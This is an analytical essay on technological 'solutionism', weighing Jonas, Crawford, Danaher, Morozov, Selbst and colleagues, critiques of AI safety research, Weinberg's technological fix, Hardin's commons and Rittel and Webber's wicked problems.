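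Jonas was not a defeatist. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books quotes him as writing that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", and that it would be the height of injustice to mock alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. The summary printed with his symposium paper *The Heuristics of Fear* describes him as hoping to be "a Cassandra in reverse". In the Greek myth, Cassandra's warnings were true but nobody believed her, whereas Jonas wanted people to believe his warnings and act on them so that they would not come true.

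If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, someone has to find out whether the warning prevented it or was wrong. This question applies to Crookes's wheat speech and to the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 forecast of famines.

Jonas and a solutionist disagree mainly about how to weigh a hopeful forecast against a frightening one. A solutionist would ask which has better evidence, while Jonas would lean toward the frightening one before seeing any evidence. His rule is hard to apply when both choices have a terrible worst case. For example, fixing nitrogen gave armies explosives, but without it a great many people would have starved. The rule helps most when only one choice risks irreversible harm on a vast scale.

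Crawford comes close to accepting Jonas's position on catastrophic and existential risks, which he exempts from trial and error. They disagree about how many technologies belong in that exception. Jonas thought that modern technology as a whole had come to carry such risks, while Crawford thinks that only a few dangerous parts of it do. Scholars often credit Jonas with laying the foundations of the precautionary principle, which Andreessen calls "deeply immoral". *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019) examines Jonas's connection to the principle.

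### Power, wisdom and the horizon

The philosopher John K. Davis gave a different reason for pessimism in a September 2020 online debate with Crawford, *Is technology actually making things better?* (Crawford and Davis 2020). He argued that technology is making people more powerful but not wiser, and that they use their new powers for selfish and short-term gain because their capacity for altruism, cooperation and long-range prudence is biologically limited.

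Crawford (2020) replied that any fair count must include the risks that technology has reduced. He described a medieval peasant who is burning the last of his coal, has lost his crops to blight and his infant to cholera, and would gladly change places with anyone alive today. The coal and the cholera are both doubtful for a medieval peasant, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Davis accepted that technology had probably been a net benefit so far, but denied that this showed it would remain one.

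Davis had the better of that exchange. The peasant example shows that life has improved, but Davis's worry was how much harm a foolish person can do. Suppose the chance that someone badly misuses a technology stays at 1 per cent a year while the damage they could do grows tenfold. The expected harm also grows tenfold, even if everyone is richer. Crawford's strongest answer is that defences improve too, since the science that lets someone alter a virus also helps others make a vaccine. That is enough only if defences keep up, and the past benefits of technology don't show that they will.

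Crawford agreed with Davis that power was outgrowing wisdom, and said he hoped to hear how people could "get wiser, faster". This is a very solutionist response, because it treats a human limitation as another problem to work on. It is not a foolish response, since institutions can give people a reason to act wisely even when they are no wiser than before. Underwriters Laboratories did this for toaster manufacturers, and much of the law does the same. But people need some wisdom to design such institutions and to submit to them. If they are short of it, they may also misjudge which problems deserve attention.

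The philosophers Nicholas Agar and Dan Weijers and the editor Stuart Whatley are milder sceptics. In *How to Think about Progress* (2024), they describe a "horizon bias", the tendency to believe that anything people can imagine doing with technology is therefore within imminent reach. They trace it to selective memory. People remember the eradication of smallpox and the moon landing, but forget what they once expected from inventions that disappointed them. They compare this to a casino that offers mystery prizes, where a gambler imagines a Porsche, wins a free steak, forgets the Porsche and hurries back for the next draw.

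Agar and colleagues' main example is cancer. In the early 1970s, they write, researchers were so confident in new chemotherapies that they expected to defeat the disease within five years. Fifty years later the treatments had made "hardly a dent" in overall cancer mortality. That judgment is somewhat harsh, since chemotherapy now cures most children with the most common leukaemia and most men with testicular cancer. But the researchers had promised far more, and Agar and colleagues want people to record the promise along with the result.

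Horizon bias, as used here, means assuming that a problem can be solved in time because it can be solved in principle. This is a serious problem for anyone who, like Crawford, relies on a long record of solved problems, because nobody has kept an equally good record of the hopes that failed. Andreessen's list of starvation, darkness and pandemics has the same defect. A solutionist can avoid the bias by attaching dates and quantities to the claim, as Crookes did, so that others can check it later. Readers can therefore identify the several dates and quantities that Crookes got wrong.

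Agar and colleagues also complain that people would rather think about laboratory-grown steaks than about eating less meat, because a technical fix makes "fewer awkward requests" of them. Crawford's definition allows for social solutions, but people who accept it can still be drawn to technical ones. These critics expect technology to make an important contribution to solving problems such as pandemics and climate change, and even defend the metaphor of declaring war on such problems because it rallies people to act together. They could count as solutionists by Crawford's definition, even if they don't share the solutionist forecast.

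### Descriptive and prescriptive optimism

Before Crawford adopted the word "solutionist", he had called himself a "paranoid optimist" and a "short-term pessimist, long-term optimist". In The Roots of Progress' *Descriptive vs. prescriptive optimism*, he wrote that neither was quite right. He settled on the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive optimism, which came out of a conversation with Tamara Winter and Trevor McKendrick.

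Descriptive optimism is the expectation that things will go well, a belief about the world that ought to change with the facts. When Crawford wrote the post, he was mildly optimistic about the effort against the coronavirus and fairly pessimistic about American politics. Prescriptive optimism is the decision to work for a good outcome whatever the forecast. Crawford connects it with "pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will", a motto that the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci adopted from the French writer Romain Rolland, and says that he is always an optimist of the will.

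A person can have descriptive optimism without prescriptive optimism, or the reverse. Someone who expects a new antibiotic but does nothing to help develop it is only a descriptive optimist, and Crawford warns that this attitude leads to complacency. A doctor who keeps working in an epidemic that she expects to get worse is a prescriptive optimist and a descriptive pessimist, which he says requires grit. On this account, solutionism is prescriptive optimism combined with an honest assessment of the danger.

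The two kinds of optimism overlap somewhat more than Crawford suggests. He calls prescriptive optimism an internal choice, but in the same post he calls it a belief about "the nature of life, intelligence, and agency". Nobody can sensibly decide to work for an outcome they are certain is impossible, so the decision includes at least a small belief about the world, that the work has some chance of succeeding.

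### Danaher's analysis

The most careful study of these positions is the philosopher John Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* (2022). Danaher treats optimism as a stance, meaning a set of beliefs and attitudes that someone commits to over time. An optimist holds that the good does or will prevail over the bad. Expecting some improvement isn't enough. For example, if life were miserable and everyone could look forward to one extra ice cream a week, things would be getting better, but nobody would have grounds for optimism. A techno-optimist adds that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail.

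The strongest version of this stance is that the good is certain to prevail by a wide margin, and that technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. The weakest is only that the good may prevail by a small margin, with technology as an important but not decisive contributor.

Danaher argues that any version needs four premises:

- A facts premise, about how things are or will be.
- A values premise, about the standards for judging them.
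- An evaluation premise, that by those standards the good prevails.
- A technology premise, that technology plays a key role in making this so.

Pinker's case for the present fits the pattern. His facts are trends such as those in lifespan and disease, and his values include health, wealth and freedom. He concludes that the good now prevails by a wide margin, partly because of innovation.

Danaher then considers five critiques. One, the values critique, is that optimists measure the wrong things, such as income and consumer choice, when a simpler life might be better. Optimists can reply with what he calls "pluralistic overwhelm", which means showing improvement by so many standards that a critic would have to reject nearly all of them.

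According to the treadmill critique, people get used to each gain and then want more, so they are never satisfied. Danaher accepts that people adapt this way, but he thinks adaptation mainly affects how satisfied they feel. A child who survives an infection is better off even if her parents come to take her survival for granted.

The unsustainability critique is that growth will exhaust the resources it depends on. Optimists point to products that now need less material, such as the aluminium drinks can, which weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. Critics reply that total aluminium use matters more than the amount in each can. Total use rises if people buy more than about seven times as many cans. Critics could make the same reply to Andreessen's observation that American carbon emissions per person are lower than a century ago, because the country's total emissions have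 more than doubled.

In a cosmic version, entropy eventually makes the whole universe cold and lifeless. Danaher cites a speculative answer from Weijers, who later co-wrote the book on horizon bias. Weijers suggests that advanced technology might let some form of life escape into new parts of the universe.

Danaher largely agrees with the insufficiency critique. People have to invent devices and can use them for good or ill, as they can nuclear technology. A society also needs institutions that generate ideas, select the good ones and put them into practice. Markets select profitable ideas and democracies select popular ones, but neither reliably selects those that will do the most good.

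Of the critiques of techno-optimism, Danaher takes the charge of irrationality most seriously, calling it "in a sense, unassailable". According to this critique, techno-optimists can't be confident about the future without knowing about inventions that nobody has made yet. Danaher cites Michael Keary's work on climate models, whose designers often assume that technology will improve smoothly, although past improvement came in unpredictable bursts. Alexander Wilson goes further and compares techno-optimism to superstition, as if being cheerful now could make the future turn out well. Danaher answers that pessimists can't see the future either, so they can't be confident that things will go badly.

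This is why he gives up the strong version. Its holders claim certainty about the future, which nobody can have, and claim that technology alone is enough, which is false. He defends a modest version based on human agency. It is at least possible that technology will help the good to prevail. Whether it does depends partly on what people do together, including which goals they choose and which institutions they build. People who believe they can succeed are more likely to act, and so more likely to succeed. They should therefore cultivate that belief and act on it.

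Solutionism is close to this modest version but differs in two ways. A solutionist doesn't have to say that the good prevails overall, and she takes dangers one at a time. She could think the world is bad on balance and still work to prevent fires. Crawford does think that the good prevails, as his peasant shows, but his definition doesn't require it.

The other difference concerns honesty. Danaher recommends a belief partly because it is useful, while Crawford's definition requires people to accept problems in full. Usually the two don't conflict, because Danaher wants people to believe only that they *can* succeed. They could conflict if the evidence were so bad that an honest observer would doubt even that. His evidence that the belief is useful comes from studies of individuals, such as patients and married couples, so applying it to whole societies is a large extrapolation.

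### Optimism under another name

Crawford called optimism versus pessimism a false choice. In his example, as the world recovered from Covid-19, optimists listed the diseases that new vaccines might soon beat, while pessimists warned that humanity would never win its evolutionary arms race with microbes. Both could be right, because people can defeat several diseases without ever winning that race.

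Do the Math's *Cerebral Disconnect* (2026) looks back on a month of posts in which the blog's author and Dave Murphy argued about whether technology will save modernity or whether modernity isn't viable at all. They reached an impasse, but they can't both be right. If industrial society can't last, people who devote their lives to repairing it are wasting much of their effort. They still have to consider whether it can last, even if they don't call themselves pessimists.

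Solutionists are not the only ones who refuse both labels. The technology critic Dave Karpf, in *On technological optimism and technological pragmatism*, won't call himself a pessimist, though he has sometimes called himself a "worrier". He doesn't expect new technologies to bring either salvation or doom. Ritchie has heard people speak of urgent, pragmatic, realistic and impatient optimism. Adam Thierer, in *A Case for Innovation and Optimism*, a conversation with Crawford, defends "rational optimism". Even Andreessen says that he believes in neither utopia nor apocalypse. Since almost everyone claims the middle ground, a critic may reasonably suspect that solutionism is just optimism under a more appealing name.

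The suspicion can take the form of a dilemma. For example, an official might have to decide whether to license a nuclear power station when her country has no permanent store for the waste, only temporary casks that will be safe for sixty years. As a solutionist, she acknowledges that the waste is dangerous and supports research on a permanent store. That doesn't tell her whether to sign the licence, because the answer depends on whether the store will be ready within sixty years. She can't decide without a forecast, and if she signs because she forecasts that the store will be ready, she is relying on optimism like anyone else.

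The best reply is that she does need a forecast, but it can be favourable or unfavourable. She might look at the geology and the local politics, conclude that the store won't be ready, and refuse the licence while still paying for the research. An optimist by identity would have been inclined to sign before looking. Doctors likewise form a separate prognosis for each patient, rather than believing that patients in general recover. They stay committed to treating a patient whatever the prognosis, but use it to decide whether he can safely go home.

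Danaher raises two difficulties for this reply. He doubts that people can stay neutral between optimism and pessimism for long, because the slightest nudge will tip them one way or the other. But this doubt concerns an overall verdict on whether the good prevails, which the official doesn't need. He also notes that some philosophers count the bare possibility of a good outcome as a weak form of optimism. By that standard solutionists are optimists, since they think their efforts might work. But the standard covers Jonas, who issued his warnings in the hope that people would heed them, as well as Andreessen, so calling solutionists optimists in this sense isn't much of an accusation.

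The reply has a weakness, because the official's forecast will be uncertain and solutionism includes no rule for acting on an uncertain forecast. Jonas's rule is to give more weight to the worse outcome. Andreessen's is nearly the opposite, to give more weight to the lives lost by waiting. Crawford decides case by case, which may be wise, but two people who accept his definition could still disagree completely about the licence.

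Crawford doesn't always keep to the modest position either. In his manifesto, he justifies believing in the next solution by saying that "humans are problem-solving animals", which is a general forecast made before anyone has looked at the particular problem. The objection therefore holds against part of his book, though not against his definition of solutionism.

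## The objection that solutionists define problems wrongly

Morozov's objection is that solutionists in his sense define a problem badly and then measure their success against their own definition. His argument, in the excerpt that Policy Options published, has four steps:

1. Someone takes a complex situation and recasts it as a problem with a computable answer.
2. The new version leaves out part of what people cared about.
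3. Some of the inefficiency or ambiguity that the solution removes was useful.
4. Because the solution is quick and cheap, it draws support away from slower and more demanding reforms.

### Online courses

Morozov's main example is online university courses. When he was writing, start-ups such as Coursera were enrolling hundreds of thousands of students, who graded one another's work and never met an instructor. Anyone who sees this as a solution for higher education has to think of education as delivering information, so success means reaching more people at a lower cost per student.

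Morozov thinks this leaves out most of what a university is for. He cites the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, who holds that education is training in how to use information, so people need more of that training as information becomes easier to find. Online students might learn plenty of facts without learning to build an argument from them.

Adam Falk, then president of Williams College in Massachusetts, reported research there showing that the best predictor of students' intellectual success was how much face-to-face contact they had with professors, ahead of their subject or grades. Coursera, by contrast, graded essays by averaging the letter grades given by five random fellow students. On Falk's evidence, the hour a professor spends on one essay is much of what the student came for, even though it looks wasteful if the aim is to deliver information cheaply.

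Morozov accepted that both kinds of teaching could coexist in an ideal world, but he expected cost-conscious university administrators to choose the one that produced the most graduates per dollar.

Falk's evidence only weakly supports such a general conclusion. Williams is a small, wealthy college, and the students who sought out their professors may have been the keenest to begin with. Many people who took online courses would not otherwise have had a professor. Morozov complains that technologists assume "what works in Palo Alto" will work in Penang, but he comes close to assuming that what works in Williamstown will work there too. A nurse in Penang who wants to learn statistics after work is choosing between an online course and a textbook.

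Later events supported Morozov's second step better than his fourth. In 2013 San Jose State University suspended a trial of for-credit online courses that it ran with the start-up Udacity, after more than half the students failed their final exams. Most people who enrolled in free online courses never finished them. But the courses did not displace universities, and the large providers turned to professional certificates and to online degrees awarded by universities. The fourth step is more likely when a fix works reasonably well, because one that fails so visibly is unlikely to draw support away from anything else.

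### Other cases

A Dutch case illustrates the second step more clearly. *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow* (Siffels and Sharon, 2024) describes the contact-tracing app that the Dutch government announced in April 2020, during its first pandemic lockdown. The government wanted the app to relieve the overburdened staff who were tracing contacts by hand. By the time it released the app six months later, the problem had changed drastically but the app had not. This can happen without anyone being foolish, because a government that has publicly committed to a product has a stronger reason to finish it than to ask what it is now for.

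The secret ballot illustrates the third step better than the seminar does. A voting app that let people prove how they had voted would make voting more transparent, and some voters might welcome that. It would also help vote buyers, who need proof that the people they pay voted as agreed.

Morozov is less convincing about a proposal by Ethan Zuckerman, then director of the MIT Center for Civic Media. As The Wilson Quarterly recounts, Zuckerman suggested that Facebook could recommend friendly strangers in distant countries, so that people in rich countries would get to know people in poor ones. Morozov objected that this treats people's limited interest in the rest of the world as a communication problem, when it has many social and psychological causes, sometimes including xenophobia. That may be so, but Facebook could have tried the idea on a few thousand users at little cost. The danger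 would have come afterwards, if the company had treated the number of chats as a measure of interest in world affairs.

### Hirschman's three themes

Morozov expected readers to call him a reactionary. He admitted that many of his criticisms fit the three kinds of conservative attack on progressive reforms that the social theorist Albert Hirschman describes in *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, and that he uses all three. Perversity arguments predict that a reform will worsen the problem, futility arguments that it will achieve nothing, and jeopardy arguments that it will endanger something people worked hard to win earlier. A critic of online courses, for example, could argue that students with many facts and little judgment are easier to mislead, that they soon forget the facts anyway, or that cheap courses will take resources away from seminars.

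Hirschman distrusted such arguments because conservatives had used them so routinely against the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state, though he didn't claim that they are always false. The perversity and futility arguments also conflict, because a reform that changes nothing can't make things worse. A critic who is free to switch between the three arguments can object to any reform, so it matters which one Morozov is using in each case and what evidence he has for it.

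Morozov thinks he differs from Hirschman's conservatives because he doesn't recommend inaction. A difference that matters more for solutionism is that he disputes the reformer's account of the problem. All three of the conservatives' kinds of argument can accept that account and still predict that the reform will go badly. If online courses taught facts superbly, cost almost nothing and left every seminar as it was, all three arguments would fail. But if Hieronymi is right about what education is, calling the result an education would still be a mistake.

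### What the reviewers said

The most common complaint about the book was that Morozov chose easy targets. Thierer (2013), in *A Net Skeptic's Conservative Manifesto*, accused him of using the excesses of a few internet enthusiasts to imply that such people were everywhere. Thierer added that for every enthusiast there was a critic publishing a book about what the internet was ruining. A review on the education technology blog Hack Education (2013) described the book as more measured than Morozov's first but still hyperbolic at moments. The Wilson Quarterly's admiring review conceded that he was very selective but excused him because public debate was so heavily tilted in technology's favour.

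That excuse would be acceptable from a campaigner, but not from someone who claims to describe how a whole industry thinks. But the selection matters less to the argument about any single case. A doctor who sees only sick people may overestimate how common a disease is and still describe its symptoms correctly.

Daniel Castro reviewed the book in *Evgeny Morozov is Not Impressed*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. He took solutionism to be the belief that the world needs fixing, and found no convincing argument for leaving social problems unsolved. But Morozov hadn't argued for leaving them unsolved. Castro made a stronger case that technologists care about more than efficiency. He mentioned designers who deliberately build the values of users and communities into their products, and long public arguments among technologists about privacy,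 security and intellectual property. If he is right, the people who redefine a problem sometimes notice what they are leaving out.

Both reviewers attacked Morozov's alternative, which was for designers to make "erratic appliances" that cause a little trouble so that their owners stop and think. One was a radio whose sound gets worse as the household uses more energy, and another was a flower-shaped lamp that keeps dimming unless someone touches its petals. According to Castro, Morozov argued that the radio creates a problem instead of fixing one, and so is not solutionist. Castro and Thierer replied that such a device is a technical means of getting people to save energy. They are surely right, because the radio's designer has already decided that the problem is the owner's habits and not, say, the landlord's insulation. The radio does still leave its owner free to decide what to do, unlike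 a system that turns down the heating by itself.

Thierer also complained that Morozov never said how far his approach should go or what it would cost, and asked whether product liability law would have to change for deliberately defective goods. He dismissed Morozov's earlier proposal for regular independent audits of computer systems because it had no detail, but European Union law now requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year.

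Powell, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, thought the argument about solutionism was much stronger than the book's other main argument, against treating the internet as a model for everything else. She thought the best chapters were those on subjects such as predictive policing, in which police use crime data to decide where to send officers. But she found the criticism underdeveloped and wanted Morozov to consider power more seriously. Predictive policing shows why power matters. Police find more crime where they patrol more, so the data can make a heavily patrolled district seem to need even more patrols. Its residents might describe the problem quite differently from the police department, but the department has more influence over which problem the software addresses because it is the buyer.

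### The solutionism trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) later gave computer scientists some of the guidance that Thierer had found missing. It describes five traps for researchers who try to make machine-learning software fair. Four are modelling only part of the system, reusing software in a setting it doesn't suit, reducing fairness to a formula, and overlooking how people change their behaviour once the software arrives. The fifth, the solutionism trap, is failing to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology. The paper advises researchers to check for this trap first, because people who start from the software and work outwards never ask whether they should build it.

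Their main example is the risk score that many American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, set bail or detain him. The score usually predicts whether the defendant will miss a hearing, but a judge may follow it, ignore it or follow it only for some defendants. A developer can therefore guarantee that the scores are fair without making the court's decisions fair.

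It is also unclear what would make a score fair. Suppose 50 of the 100 defendants in one group would reoffend if released, and 20 of the 100 in another. A tool flags 80 per cent of the future reoffenders in each group, and in each group 80 per cent of those it flags would reoffend. But it also wrongly flags 20 per cent of the defendants in the first group who would not have reoffended (10 of 50), compared with 5 per cent in the second (4 of 80). When groups reoffend at different rates, no tool that makes mistakes can equalise all three percentages between them.

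The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score, was of this kind. Journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed across groups, and its makers replied that it was equally accurate for each group.

Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters, because mathematics can't settle it. Selbst and colleagues warn that researchers may become "accidental kingmakers" by listening to the groups they already know, while the people subject to the technology usually have little say. They borrow the term "closure by redefinition" from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, which means calling a problem solved after redefining it as something one's existing solution can do. Morozov's second step is the same redefinition, but Selbst and colleagues also explain who benefits from it.

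They recommend comparing a proposed tool with the existing human process, and with policies that would make the tool unnecessary, such as releasing people charged with non-violent crimes by default. This is good advice, but their reasons for caution also apply to such policies. They oppose building a tool when people disagree about what fairness is, or when human behaviour is too complex to model. Both problems could arise with a new bail law. They would answer that "code calcifies", meaning it fixes one side's definition in place. A statute does this too, but legislators have to debate it in public first. That chance to object seems to matter more than whether the solution is software.

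### Resisting AI solutionism

By 2025 academic critics were applying the word "solutionism" to artificial intelligence in general. In *Resisting AI Solutionism*, Reyes-Cruz, Spors and colleagues proposed a workshop at that year's CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, because people were treating AI as a necessary and unquestioned solution to social problems. The workshop's website (CHI, *Resisting AI Solutionism*, 2025) defines solutionism as the idea that "technology provides solutions to complex social problems", and credits the definition to Lindtner and colleagues (2016). The definition seems broad enough to cover the belief that vaccines help to end epidemics.

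The organisers' questions were better than the definition. They asked who is in a position to refuse AI, and whether people should resist the technology itself, the harm it does or the distribution of power around it. One of their examples of resistance is Turkopticon, a service that lets workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, keep track of which employers pay honestly. Turkopticon is also a technological answer to a social problem, but unlike an employer's rating system, it is based on the workers' idea of bad conduct. In a paper for the workshop, *Emphasizing Deliberation and Critical Thinking in an AI Hype World*, Rogers (2025) thought banning the technology was unlikely to work. She recommended using it slowly and deliberately, and sometimes not at all.

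Pi (2025), in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, directed the objection at people who study the dangers of AI. AI safety researchers fit Crawford's definition of solutionists, so this version of the objection bears more directly on his view. Pi thinks many of them have chosen the wrong problem, because they ask how to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could surpass people at nearly all mental tasks, but not whether anyone should build it.

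Pi first complains that the field treats AGI as inevitable. Experts disagree about whether and when it will arrive, and acting as though it must come could help to bring it about. Pi points out that societies have limited research in other fields, such as nuclear weapons and human embryos. The complaint fits some researchers but is too sweeping. In March 2023 many safety researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and asked whether people should develop such minds at all. Preparing for something also doesn't imply that it is inevitable. A government can plan for a neighbour's nuclear weapons while trying to stop the neighbour from building them.

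Pi also complains that the field neglects power. The companies trying to build AGI fund safety research and hire independent researchers, so the field pays attention to managing the technology but not to stopping it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that once people define the risk as human extinction, every other problem looks tiny, and funding goes to preventing extinction. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, had put $336 million into AI safety research. This resembles Morozov's fourth step, except that the favoured problem isn't cheap or quick to solve. The figure alone doesn't show that anyone misdirected the money, since $336 million would be a small sum to spend on even a modest chance of extinction. Critics would have to show which other work lost support as a result.

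The remaining complaint is that a closed group of experts makes the decisions. Pi contrasts the closed-door discussions at the British government's AI Safety Summit with the French summit that followed, whose organisers gathered more than 10,000 contributions from citizens, though mostly from Europe and America. Some evidence suggests that the research field, at least, is opening up. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports suspicion of the field among other computer scientists, but also a roughly twentyfold rise over three years in applications to one of its main training programmes. Adding more computer scientists would not give the public a say in the field.

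The journal published its peer reviews of the commentary. Elsner (2025) found the point about inevitability familiar and the point about institutions the most interesting. He wondered whether the critical research Pi wanted already existed outside "AI safety", since many of those who oppose these systems avoid the term "AI". Siffels (2025), who had co-written the study of the Dutch app, agreed that the three perils mattered but said that Pi hadn't shown how they followed from solutionism. Believing that a technology is inevitable is technological determinism, which is a different mistake. She also asked whether truly independent evaluators would solve the problem of companies' power over safety evaluations. She suggested that the commentary might work better as a call for a more democratic debate. She is right, and Pi could drop the word "solutionism" with very little loss to the argument.

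### Crawford's disclaimer

Crawford would reply that he doesn't limit solutions to technology. Thierer suggested much the same in 2013, when he proposed jeering at overzealous techno-solutionism "while still cheering on solution-seeking". This is a good answer to complaints about tools, and it avoids the solutionism trap as Selbst and colleagues define it, because it doesn't require anyone to begin with software. Crawford's fuller definition also requires people to measure and diagnose a problem before they treat it, which answers the charge of haste.

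It leaves open who decides what the problem is, and his own example of road safety shows why that matters. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how many Americans in the early 1920s blamed cars for killing pedestrians, many of them children, on streets that everyone had shared. In 1923 more than 40,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for devices that would limit cars to 25 miles an hour. Local motoring interests campaigned against the measure and voters rejected it. Across the country, the car industry and motor clubs promoted the view that careless pedestrians were to blame for their own deaths. They popularised the insult "jaywalker", backed laws on where people could cross, and supported school lessons teaching children to keep out of the road.

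These measures were legal, educational and cultural, the kinds of solution that Crawford adds to engineering ones. They probably saved lives, but they also established a definition of the problem that favoured drivers.

In *Jason Crawford on How Technology Expands Human Choice and Control*, a Foresight Institute podcast interview, Crawford redefines the problem of climate change. He proposes that people aim at "controlling climate change" instead of stopping it, and work towards a "thermostat for the Earth". But someone would have to choose the temperature, and a farmer in Siberia may want a warmer planet than a farmer in Bangladesh does. Stopping climate change also implies a target, though one that is easier to agree on, because people have built their cities and farms for roughly the climate they have. Crawford could say that a treaty would settle the temperature. The treaty would then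 probably be a harder problem than the thermostat, and engineers could build the thermostat without making any progress on the treaty.

The objection is much weaker where people already agree about the harm. Fire insurers chose the problem Underwriters Laboratories worked on because they were paying for the fires, and this did no damage because homeowners didn't want fires either. Where people disagree, as they do about courts and universities, a solutionist could let the people affected help define the problem before anyone pays for a solution. Crawford's definition of solutionism allows this but doesn't require it.

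Questioning how a problem is defined takes time, and people who profit from a harm can exploit the process. Soft-drink companies have paid for research that presents obesity mainly as a shortage of exercise. Morozov is right that people can describe obesity in more than one way, but he gives little guidance on choosing between a description that patients would recognise and one that a drinks company has paid for.

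## The objection that engineering can fix only some kinds of problem

Even when people agree on what a problem is, engineering may be the wrong way to solve it. Nearly everyone wants children to read well, for example, but no invention improves reading as reliably as a vaccine prevents measles. The modern debate about which problems engineers can solve began with a physicist who hoped they could solve many.

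### Weinberg's technological fix

Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), Weinberg argued that social problems are hard to solve because a great many people must be persuaded to behave differently, while technical problems require far fewer decisions. He therefore asked how many social problems engineers could get around by turning them into technical ones.

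Weinberg thought the most important new fix was the intrauterine device, because a woman has to decide to use it only once, whereas the pill requires motivation every day. His other main example was California's water supply. Social engineers wanted Californians to use less water or people in the Midwest not to move there, but Weinberg wanted to desalinate seawater with nuclear reactors, which would deprive nobody else of a supply. He even credited the hydrogen bomb with a sort of peace, because leaders were frightened of it, even though they had become no kinder.

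Weinberg's forecasts had mixed results. He cited India as a promising case for the intrauterine device, but the number of women accepting it there peaked within about two years, because many had heavy bleeding and clinics gave them little follow-up care. He also expected huge nuclear desalination plants on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and eventually water at less than ten cents per thousand gallons, or about a dollar in today's money. Israel now gets most of its drinking water from the sea, and the cheapest new plants there and in the Persian Gulf sell water for around $1.50 per thousand gallons. But these plants use membranes and ordinary electricity, and they took decades longer than he expected. Like Crookes, Weinberg was right that people could solve the problem, though not with the technology he expected.

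Weinberg also accepted most of what his critics said. He called fixes incomplete and "metastable", meaning they last only until something disturbs them, and said they tend to replace one social problem with another. Newberry, in *Technological Fix*, quotes him as calling them "at best temporary expedients". In the essay, Weinberg attributes that complaint to social engineers but agrees with them. Johnston (2018), in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, reads him as hinting that engineers might eventually supplant social scientists and even lawmakers. But Weinberg concludes that technology will never replace social engineering, though it gives social engineers more options and more time. He then asks the government to put its laboratories to work on social problems, and as the director of one he stood to gain.

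### Hardin's pasture

Two years later, the ecologist Garrett Hardin reached the opposite conclusion about population growth, which Weinberg had hoped to ease with the intrauterine device. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, published in *Science* in 1968, he argued that some problems, including population growth, have no technical solution. He defined a technical solution as one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and demands little or no change in people's values. He compared these problems to noughts and crosses, in which a player cannot be sure of beating a competent opponent without breaking the rules, however hard they study the game.

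Hardin illustrated the difficulty with the example of a pasture that anyone may use. Suppose ten herders share it, and one more cow would earn its owner $100 but cost the group $150 in lost grazing. The owner bears only a tenth of that cost, so he gains $85 by adding the cow while the group loses $50. Every herder has the same incentive, so they all add cows until they ruin the pasture. An agronomist who doubled the grass would only postpone this, because each herder would still gain by adding another cow.

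A rule of the kind Hardin called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" would help. Parking meters and taxes are everyday examples. He thought people should accept a similar limit on how many children they have.

The argument about the pasture is sound as long as nobody can limit its use. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented many communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and fisheries for generations by making their own rules. Her findings support Hardin's claim that the solution isn't technical, though engineers can make such rules easier to enforce, as they have with barbed wire and satellite tracking of fishing boats.

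He was wrong about population. The average number of children per woman worldwide has fallen from about five in the late 1960s to a little over two, mostly in countries that never forced anyone to have fewer children. Contraceptives helped a great deal, but parents also wanted smaller families once more children survived and more girls went to school. In the mid-1970s, Indian officials pressed millions of people into being sterilised, and public anger helped bring down the government.

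### Wicked problems

Hardin's herders agree that they want a healthy pasture. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, were interested in problems where people don't agree even on the goal. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) they called these wicked problems, and contrasted them with tame ones such as working out the structure of a chemical compound, where the chemist knows what the question is and can tell when she has answered it.

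Planners who set out to reduce poverty can't define the problem first and look for solutions afterwards, because each description of the problem implies a remedy. If poverty is a shortage of income, they could send people money. If the shortage comes from a lack of skills, they might need to improve schools, and if pupils are too ill to learn, they might need clinics. Planners also have no test for whether they have finished, and usually stop because they run out of time or money. They can't experiment freely either, because a city that builds a motorway through a neighbourhood to see how it works can't then restore the old streets.

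Rittel and Webber listed ten such properties, and few problems fully have all of them. Most wicked problems also have tame parts. Doctors can measure the lead in a poor child's blood, and builders can remove the old paint it came from, without agreeing on what poverty is. Some experiments have also become cheaper since 1973, as governments have learned to test policies such as cash payments on a few thousand families first. People who call a whole subject wicked may therefore neglect the parts they could solve now. Solutionists are more likely to make the opposite mistake and claim to have dealt with poverty when they have only removed the paint.

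### Vaccination and reading

Yaqub (2015) repeats an old question of the economist Richard Nelson's: why could Americans put a man on the moon but not improve life in the ghetto? Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, gave part of an answer in *Nature* in December 2008. They proposed three rules for recognising the social problems that technology can fix. Steven Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, a post on his research-policy blog, reproduces them:

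1. The technology must "largely embody the cause–effect relationship connecting problem to solution".
2. Its effects must be "assessable using relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria".
3. Research and development is most likely to contribute decisively when it improves "a standardized technical core that already exists".

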